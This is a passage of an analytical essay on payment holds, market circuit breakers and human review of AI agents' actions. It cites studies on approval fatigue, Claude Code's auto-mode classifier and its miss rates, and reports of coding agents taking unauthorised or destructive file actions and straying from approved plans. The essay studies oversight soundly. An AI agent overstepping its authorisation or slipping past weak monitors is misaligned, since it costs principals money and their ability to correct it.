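*Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz, 2015) reports a large internet experiment with a longer cooling-off period of 24 hours. Some participants bargained over cash and others over tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, which the researchers used to imitate high stakes. Players rejected unfair offers less often in the lottery version than in the cash version. The wait reduced rejections further in the lottery version but made no real difference in the cash version. A day's delay is therefore not reliably better than ten minutes, and its effect may depend on what people think is at stake.

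These results support the idea behind a hold on scam payments, if fear affects a victim the way anger affects an insulted bargainer. They are weaker evidence about reviewing a delegate's purchases, because the players saw the whole offer and had no hidden error to find. A manager checking a delegate's orders mainly needs to notice errors such as a wrong part number. Delay also made players more willing to accept a poor deal. That increased their earnings in the game, but a principal who calms down about an overpriced hotel room might keep a booking they would be better off cancelling.

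### A principal who never looks

What happens when nobody responds matters more to an absent principal than the length of the delay.

| Delay | What starts it | Length | If the customer does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK hold | Bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to four business days | Bank investigates, then pays or refuses on its usual grounds |
| Brazil, precautionary block | Recipient's bank suspects fraud | Up to 72 hours | Recipient's bank analyses the payment |
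| Singapore, rapid draining | More than half the balance leaves within 24 hours | 24 hours | Bank makes the payment |
| India, April 2026 proposal | Transfer of ₹10,000 or more | One hour | Bank makes the payment |
| India, trusted person (draft) | Transfer above the customer's chosen amount | One hour | Trusted person decides; if they are silent too, bank rejects it |
| US door-to-door sales | The sale | Three business days | Sale stands |
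| EU distance sales | Delivery of goods, or the contract for services | 14 days | Sale stands |

The repair company's delegate finished its 500 orders at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, and the manager opened the log on Thursday. A 24-hour hold on the payments, with automatic release, would have delayed the loss without reducing it, because the last payment would have left by 6 a.m. on Wednesday.

If silence meant refusal, as in India's trusted-person draft, none of the payments would have gone out. But the good orders would have failed too, so the company would have to appoint someone to answer within the hour or accept that its agent could buy nothing overnight. Under the British and Brazilian measures, bank staff look at the payment even if the customer does not. Staff can recognise signs of fraud, but they cannot know that the company wanted a different supplier.

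Under a right to withdraw, a principal who does nothing is still bound by the purchase. The European version has one advantage over a hold on the payment, because its period for goods starts when they arrive, and 100 boxes of mugs in the hall are harder to overlook than a line in a log. A consumer who ignored every notification would still have two weeks after the delivery to withdraw. Purchases with no physical delivery, such as software subscriptions, lack this advantage.

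Many holds also would not cover a delegate's ordinary shopping. The Indian measures exclude merchant payments, and the FCA confirmed that the British measure does not cover card payments started by the payee. These exemptions make sense for preventing scams, because card users have other remedies, but buying from merchants is most of what a shopping delegate does.

### Urgent and honest payments

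Every hold also delays some people who have made no mistake. According to Fintech News Singapore, readers complained in The Straits Times about delays to genuine transfers after Singapore's rule took effect. One objected to a hold on a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank. The banks replied that they cannot see who owns an account elsewhere. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a guide for the bank's customers, confirms that nobody can opt out. DollarsAndSense's *How Long Will It Take To Transfer S$1 million*, a personal finance article, estimates that moving that much out of a savings account takes at least a few days.

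Banks bear only part of the cost of a delay. In Singapore they continue to pay interest on the money they hold, but they advise customers to plan ahead for urgent transactions such as share purchases. In Britain, the bank has to cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, but it owes nothing for a missed investment. When a Brazilian bank blocks a payment after it arrives, the recipient has to wait for the money, even an honest seller who may already have handed over the goods.

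Some respondents to the FCA's consultation raised a related problem in Britain with open banking payments, in which a customer authorises a transfer straight from a bank account through another firm's app. If the bank holds the payment, the merchant may assume that the customer cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. The firm that started the payment cannot cancel it during the hold. The FCA declined to require banks to notify that firm, though it said it would consider the issue in its wider work on open banking. An AI delegate could make this worse if it took the lack of confirmation to mean that the purchase had failed and bought the same thing from another seller, because its user would pay twice once the hold ended.

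Cooling-off rights spare honest buyers the wait but shift much of the cost to sellers, who have to handle returns and may resell the goods for less. Sellers can recover some of that cost by raising prices for everyone, including customers who never cancel. They might bear it easily while withdrawals are rare. But if AI agents made returning goods as easy as buying them, a user's agent could routinely order five jackets, keep the cheapest good one and withdraw from the other four contracts. Since June 2026, EU law has required online sellers to offer a withdrawal function on their websites, which would make this easier to automate.

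## Halts, pre-trade limits and batch auctions in financial markets

Stock and futures exchanges also delay trades on purpose, for anything from a fraction of a second to the rest of the day. A trading halt stops everyone at once, unlike a bank's hold on a payment, which delays one customer. American exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices fall too far, in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6% in a day. A much shorter crash in 2010 strongly influenced the present rules.

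### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the summary of the joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas on an earlier occasion the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual selling and programs that considered price and time.

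The program sold more as trading volume rose, on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell by computer within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the firms raised the volume to 50,000 by trading the same contracts among themselves, the program would sell 4,500, even with no new buyers.

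The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the buy orders waiting in the market shrank to under 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can set off the next. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that the safeguard pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini's price outside a set range of six points either way. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, according to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry.

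When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The joint report credits the pause with giving people time to reassess and programs time to reset. That is plausible, though one event cannot show how far prices would have fallen without the pause. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

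The five-second pause did not stop the fund company's program. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising. Other traders' software had time to respond during the pause, but nobody at the fund company could have reviewed a $4.1 billion sale in five seconds.

Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. So many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Staff who switched to manual trading could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Sellers who had agreed to take any price then traded against stub quotes, placeholder offers that firms posted far from the market price only to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

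The exchanges' own safeguards may have added to the trouble. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too quickly, while other exchanges carried on as usual. CFTC and SEC staff reported that some people thought the slowdown had sent orders to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers, and that others thought it had attracted buyers.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. This cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold at $17 did not. Trading firms complained that the process was opaque, and the joint report acknowledged that uncertainty about which trades will stand can make firms less willing to trade. The SEC then approved the fixed standards that later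 left Knight Capital with most of its mistaken trades.

### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which it had proposed in January, before the Flash Crash. Some brokers were letting customers' computers send orders to exchanges through the brokers' own access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives this practice, and the growing speed and automation of trading, as reasons for the rule.

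The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. Its software then checks every order and rejects any that would exceed a limit or that looks like a mistake. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, a legal news site, these checks have to be automatic and come before the trade. For example, if a customer with a $10 million limit has already bought $9.8 million of shares and its program orders another $500,000, the broker's software rejects the order before it reaches the exchange. Surveillance staff also get an immediate report of each completed trade.

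With limited exceptions, the SEC requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer's program therefore cannot raise its own limit or turn off the check. A limit on an AI agent offers much less protection if the agent can change the settings. AP2 is closer to the broker arrangement, because the firm that holds the user's payment details checks each purchase against limits the user has already signed.

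A broker can still set the limits badly or fail to connect them to anything, as Knight Capital did in 2012. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, left some order types out of the price checks, or relied on a supplier's controls without understanding how they worked. A $10 million limit, for example, would catch few errors by a customer who normally trades $200,000 a day.

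### Price bands and market-wide halts

The exchanges first responded to the penny trades by pausing a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. But a share could still trade at a ridiculous price before the pause began. The exchanges later replaced this rule with the Limit Up/Limit Down Plan, which sets a moving band around each share's recent price and prevents trades outside it. With a band of 5%, for example, a share with a reference price of $40 could trade only between $38 and $42. If the price gets stuck at either edge of the band, the exchange pauses the share.

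Futures exchanges also monitor how quickly a price moves. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes "velocity logic", which uses the highest and lowest prices over a very short period. Unlike a velocity limit on a payment card, it measures the change in price and ignores the number of transactions.

If the whole market falls far enough, the exchanges halt trading in all shares and share options together. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and FINRA with advisers from large financial firms, sets out the rules. The table adds the index levels that would apply if the S&P 500 had closed at 5,000 the day before.

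| Fall since previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. In 2010 the lowest trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and it did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The index fell about 9% in the Flash Crash, mostly after 2:30 p.m., when even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

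### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide halts were first used in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. Each followed a 7% fall. Three came within six minutes of the market opening, including the one on 16 March, which came after one second.

The halts reached some markets late. CME staff listened to a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute after each halt began. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a position paper by the trading firm Optiver, notes that coordinated rules do not apply in American markets outside regular hours, when software can keep trading but fewer people are watching.

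The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's global trade body, also found that returns stabilised on average after these halts.

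Both groups speak largely for exchanges, which have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the halts, because share prices often move most in the first minutes of the day, so some of the calm after an early halt would probably have come anyway. The halts did not end the falls either, and on 16 March the index dropped as much as 12.2% and closed 12% down.

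### Rushing to sell before the halt

Critics worry that a halt can speed up the fall that triggers it. Traders may rush to sell as the price nears its limit because they fear they will soon be unable to, a pattern that *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes as the magnet effect. If the index is down 6.5% and the exchange will close for the day at 7%, someone who planned to sell in the afternoon has a reason to sell now. If enough people do so, their sales trigger the closure.

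China suspended its market-wide circuit breaker within days of its first use in January 2016. Later that year, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited some evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market neared the 7% fall that would close it, because traders tried to finish first. The subcommittee recommended raising the first American trigger to 10%. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) also found that trading volume rose as shares approached a trigger, and explained this with a model by the economist Subrahmanyam in which a nearby halt makes prices swing more. Volume might have risen in a crash anyway, so this does not prove that the approaching halt caused the increase.

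The United States had a similar experience in 1997. On 27 October, the exchanges stopped trading for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or about 4.5%. When they reopened, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and trading ended for the day. Many in the industry thought the two triggers were too low and too close together, and that the threat of an early closure may have added to the selling.

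The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020, and the one member who had also sat on the SEC's advisory subcommittee agreed. The group argued mainly that the index was not drawn to either trigger, because it kept falling after each halt and reached lows between 8% and 12.2%. But the lows after a halt are weak evidence of whether traders rushed to trade before it, and three of the halts came too early in the day for anyone to observe much of a rush. The data are also too few to settle the question, because the index had fallen 6% on only five days since the price bands began. On four of those days it went on to reach 7%.

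Other research is mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits* cites a study of the Tehran stock exchange that found a magnet effect, mainly among institutional investors, and another study that found price limits worked well when prices were falling. Much probably depends on the length of the halt, because a trader who fails to sell before a 15-minute halt can do so soon afterwards but has to wait until the next day if the market closes.

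### Grouping orders in time

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim propose building a very short wait into ordinary trading. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time as they arrive, which rewards tiny advantages in speed. For example, the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, trades in Chicago, while SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades in New York. When the E-mini's price jumps, SPY's should follow, but some sellers' offers remain at the old price for a few milliseconds. The fastest trader buys from them at a profit. The economists estimate that this happened about a thousand times a day in this one pair and was worth about $75 million a year.

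Trading firms spend heavily on this race. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private $300 million cable project from 2010 that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Between 2005 and 2011, the duration of the typical opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each barely changed. Sellers who expect to lose the race charge all buyers slightly more to protect themselves.

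In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as 100 milliseconds, then executes all trades at the single price where the number of shares people want to buy matches the number on sale. Orders that arrive earlier in the interval get no advantage. A trader who is three milliseconds faster than the rest benefits only if news arrives so close to the auction that nobody else can react in time. With a lead of d and an interval of T, this happens for a fraction d/T of news, which is 3% here and would be 0.3% with one auction a second. Even then, several fast firms will usually have the same news and must outbid one another, so most of the profit goes to the seller.

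Exchanges already hold batch auctions at the start of the day and after a halt. In March 2020 the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares on average as the opening auctions had in January, so traders did not abandon them in a crisis. This is weak evidence about how well ten auctions a second would work all day. Some exchanges have instead tried a speed bump, a tiny fixed delay on incoming orders. If every order waits equally long, the fastest trader still arrives first, so a speed bump protects sellers only if they can update their old prices while the orders wait.

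All of these delays are too short for a person to review anything, since a blink alone lasts about 400 milliseconds. They benefit the people who write trading software. Cramton and colleagues argue that firms would have less reason to sacrifice the reliability of their code for speed.

### Halting one agent instead of a market

Part of the original case for circuit breakers was that principals needed time. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that a halt lets brokers contact their clients for new instructions or more money. Clients can take a few minutes to answer because nobody else can trade in the meantime. When one company holds its own delegate's orders for review, the rest of the market keeps trading. If the delegate finds 100 pumps at $200 each and the manager takes four hours to approve the order, the supplier may have raised the price to $210 by then, adding $1,000 to the bill.

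One advantage of a hold on a single agent is that a person can decide when it ends. CME's pause ended automatically, and the fund company's program kept selling. The trading firms' own pauses in 2010 worked more like a hold, because before resuming, staff considered whether the price data were wrong and how much risk the firm already carried. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m., as firms finished these checks and returned. The pauses hurt people who needed to sell in the meantime. A single repair company that stopped its delegate overnight would do no such harm, but thousands of companies might if their delegates ran the same software and stopped at the same signal.

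Exchanges can also use public prices to decide when to intervene. A delegate that orders the wrong part at list price does not move any price, so its principal needs a different trigger, such as the number or total value of orders. A price band would still catch some mistakes. The reporter's OpenAI agent could not have bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 if it had been unable to pay more than 20% above the usual price. But the band would not have stopped the repair company's 500 orders if the unapproved suppliers charged normal prices.

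Batching could help principals more directly if sellers used longer intervals. Suppose a supplier sells its last 50 pumps to the first delegate that accepts. A company that requires a manager's approval will lose to one that does not, so companies have a reason to drop the approval step. If the supplier instead collects bids until 5 p.m. and sells to the highest bidders, a manager can spend an hour checking the order before then without putting the company at a disadvantage. This requires a seller that is willing to wait, and a hotel with an empty room tonight may not be.

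## Do people use the chance to review? Experiments and usage records

A manager who has an hour to check a bid for 50 pumps can protect the company only by reading it. Most of the evidence on whether people read such requests comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer and ask permission before certain steps. These agents rarely buy anything, but a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of their requests in a day, so their makers have large records of how people review an AI agent's actions.

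### One dangerous command

The most direct test appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Claude Code, its coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers with "auto mode", in which a classifier, a separate AI model, checks actions and blocks those it labels dangerous.

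To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

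Testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that it let through. The classifier missed 116 commands in all, so a second check by people like these testers would have caught about 5% of them.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which could explain part of the drop. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, since even fresh testers missed about five commands out of six. In Turan's model, an exhausted simulated reviewer still catches 20%, more than these testers caught early in a session.

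A principal's losses depend heavily on whether reviewers have occasional lapses or never read at all. Suppose the repair company's delegate had asked a manager to approve each of its 500 unauthorised orders of $240. If the manager had a separate 13.6% chance of noticing the problem at each prompt, they would approve about six orders on average, worth some $1,500, before objecting and stopping the delegate. If instead 13.6% of managers read their prompts and the rest approve everything, the company would probably end up with all 500 orders, worth $120,000. An experiment that shows each person only one dangerous command cannot distinguish between these cases.

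Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and used the result to support a change that also means fewer interruptions for users. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, which may have made them careless, though people who know they are being evaluated may take more care. The actions were coding commands, not payments. A person needs technical knowledge to see that a command will wipe a server, but almost anyone can question a $2,400 payment to an unknown supplier. However, a wrong part number may be as hard to spot as a bad command.

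The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions without proper authorisation, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A delegate's purchases would raise the same difficulty, because a $240 order is only a mistake if the company it was placed for didn't want it. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who review every action carefully, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

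Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### Eighteen requests in a day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people on requests much closer to those of a shopping delegate. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

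One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had allowed eight harmless actions in advance and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how many participants approved some of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked.

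| Unrequested action | Approved each action | AI model screened first | Wrote rules first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who judged every action refused about 60% of those that went too far, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The requests they saw were in plain words and gave the recipient or amount. There were only 18, and more than a third went too far, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A developer who sees one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones has much less reason to. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have liked the idea of travel insurance, particularly when no real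 money was at stake.

These participants spent about 142 seconds on the whole day's decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. At that pace, the repair company's manager could decide on 500 orders in about 66 minutes, but eight seconds would hardly be enough to check a part number against a catalogue.

The standing rules failed to protect people because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. They saw fewer prompts than those who judged every action (10.9 on average instead of 18) but approved more of the actions that went too far. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went through.

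Yan could not establish why. The people most likely to refuse may have already chosen "never" and so seen no prompt, leaving more permissive people to answer. But that cannot explain the purchases, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending. Even if the other four had all refused the lounge pass, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of those who judged every action. The groups were small, and Yan recruited more than half of this group later, without random assignment. The 16 people from the original random sample showed a similar pattern overall.

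Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a principal's confidence may be a poor guide to whether the review is working.

### Single prompts and whole plans

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, close to the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the classifier checks only actions that existing rules don't cover. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew that the planted command was dangerous.

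Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve, and users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single prompts. This may favour batched approval. Someone who reads a plan before the work starts can see how the steps fit together and change them easily, without having to approve a new step every few seconds. The repair company's manager might accept a $240 order from an unfamiliar supplier, but would probably question a plan to buy from 60 unfamiliar suppliers overnight.

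The figures do not prove that people review plans better, because plans and prompts differ in content. A user who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach, or may realise from reading it that the original request was unclear. If 39% of plans and 3% of single actions were unsuitable, perfect reviewers would produce these same rates. Plans may also be more common for difficult tasks. A fair test would randomly assign people to see the same dangerous act either as a single prompt or as a step in a plan, then compare how many in each group object. Anthropic's usage records can't provide that comparison.

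An agent may also depart from an approved plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. In a small preliminary study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), the agents' most frequent error was carrying out a different action from the one they had listed. One agent listed 4 July as the start date it had chosen for a trip, but the screen showed 9 July.

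Zhou and colleagues then tested a compromise between approving every step and checking only at the end. In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once checking only at the end and once also checking at points chosen by a mathematical model. The model weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. For example, if an agent takes five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, the chance that all five go right is only 32%. Once the user has verified the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth, so a single check covers the last two steps, which are fairly reliable.

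Tasks took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. But the model accounts only for time, and it assumes that the agent can redo a step that went wrong. An agent can correct a shopping basket, but often not a completed purchase. A schedule for purchases would need a check before every irreversible act, even one the agent rarely got wrong.

### From approving to interrupting

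People who use Claude Code a lot approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

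The rise in automatic approval could mean that people stop reviewing once they get used to an agent. Anthropic instead thinks that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupt more often, and they would probably interrupt less if they had lost interest.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. New users also start with a setting that asks them to approve every action, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study followed people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

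Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Of all interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users already had enough help. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These records show that many people pay attention, but not how many harmful acts they would stop.

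Interviews support the idea that people change how they supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Some also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it passed its tests.

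Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. In addition, 76.6% said they check riskier requests, such as those to write, delete or gain extra privileges, more carefully.

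The same survey contains evidence of fatigue. Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% approve them by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, did not plan to read anything the agent produced. Yet 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, far more than the 13.6% of testers who caught the dangerous command. The survey volunteers may have been more careful than the testers, or may have overrated their own care. People can also read a command carefully and still not understand that it is dangerous.

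Users' settings are less consistent with active supervision. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. People can still watch an agent with the checks off, but the program doesn't prompt them to.

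Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in April and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. They compare these requests to browser security warnings, more than 90% of which users click through without reading. They also note that every click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that no system had a principled way to narrow it again. None of the systems then relied on an AI model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Four months later, auto mode, in which a classifier can block the agent's actions, became Claude Code's default for most subscribers. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps, which people also use for work other than coding. The user is still consulted if the classifier blocks three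 actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about a person who mainly watches. They argue, mainly from studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for its failures. The growing number of interruptions in Claude Code gives no sign of such a decline so far, but the February study covers only a few months, and a user can interrupt often and still miss the important mistakes.

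### When watching comes too late

Many users seem to have stopped reading each request, though many similar users still watch the work. Watching can protect a principal in place of approval only if the act is slow enough to interrupt or can be undone afterwards. Approval in advance can work even when neither is true, but only if the person reads the request.

Software developers can usually undo mistakes, because they can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails. Anthropic warns that people may be slower to move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Coding agents can still cause permanent damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026.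 Some described flaws that had not yet caused harm. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack, users noticed immediately in 83% of those where the researchers could tell when the user found out, and later in 10%. Of those with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

If both percentages applied to the same cases, at least 23% of users would have noticed immediately and still lost something permanently. These reports, like other published accounts of accidents, probably overstate how often a loss is permanent, but they show that noticing quickly is not enough to prevent one, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.

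User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information, with a few reports in both groups. For example, even a careful reader might approve a request to run a setup script because it looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues also considered whether they could reverse an action. One relied on backups to recover from deletions, and the researchers recommend that permission prompts state whether the user can undo the action.

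The delegate in the earlier model places 30 orders of $40 a minute, so in a typical 45-second turn it would place 22 orders, worth $880. A manager watching the screen might stop it partway through and ask the supplier to cancel the orders already placed. By early January 2026, one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes, about as long as Knight Capital's router traded out of control. In that time the delegate would place 1,350 orders, worth $54,000, and few managers would watch a screen that long. If the supplier ships the next morning or accepts returns, a manager who checks at the end of the day can still recover most of the money. If the delegate buys data with stablecoins, the payment may be final before anyone reads the log, and only a decision made beforehand can prevent the loss.

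People could review only the actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that its customers run, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would ask its user about eight of them, which should cause little fatigue. But the testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, and about four in ten of Yan's participants approved a lounge pass that nobody had requested, so the prompts would probably have to be clearer as well as fewer. The share of irreversible actions would also be much higher for many purchasing agents. Almost half the actions in Anthropic's sample were software engineering, whereas an agent that buys data with stablecoins makes an irreversible payment with every purchase.

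## Limits, holds and batched approval designed for AI agents

If every payment an agent makes is irreversible, there are two ways to limit its mistakes. Its principal can decide in advance what it may buy, or somebody can add a delay between the agent's decision and the payment. Wallet makers and payment firms already build purchase limits into working software, but most designs for delays have not been implemented.

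### Delays between organisations

Reid and colleagues propose several ways to add time for review and consider who could impose each one. A company that runs every agent in a system can slow them all on its own. When its agents trade with other companies' agents in a shared marketplace, only the marketplace's contract and software can impose a delay on both sides. On the open internet, no operator controls the exchange between agents, so each company can restrain only its own agents.

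One proposal for shared marketplaces is a clearance period in which a principal can still stop a transaction its agent has agreed to. Both agents would first issue a short, structured statement of the terms. Reviewers reading it might notice if the two companies meant different things by a word such as "delivery".

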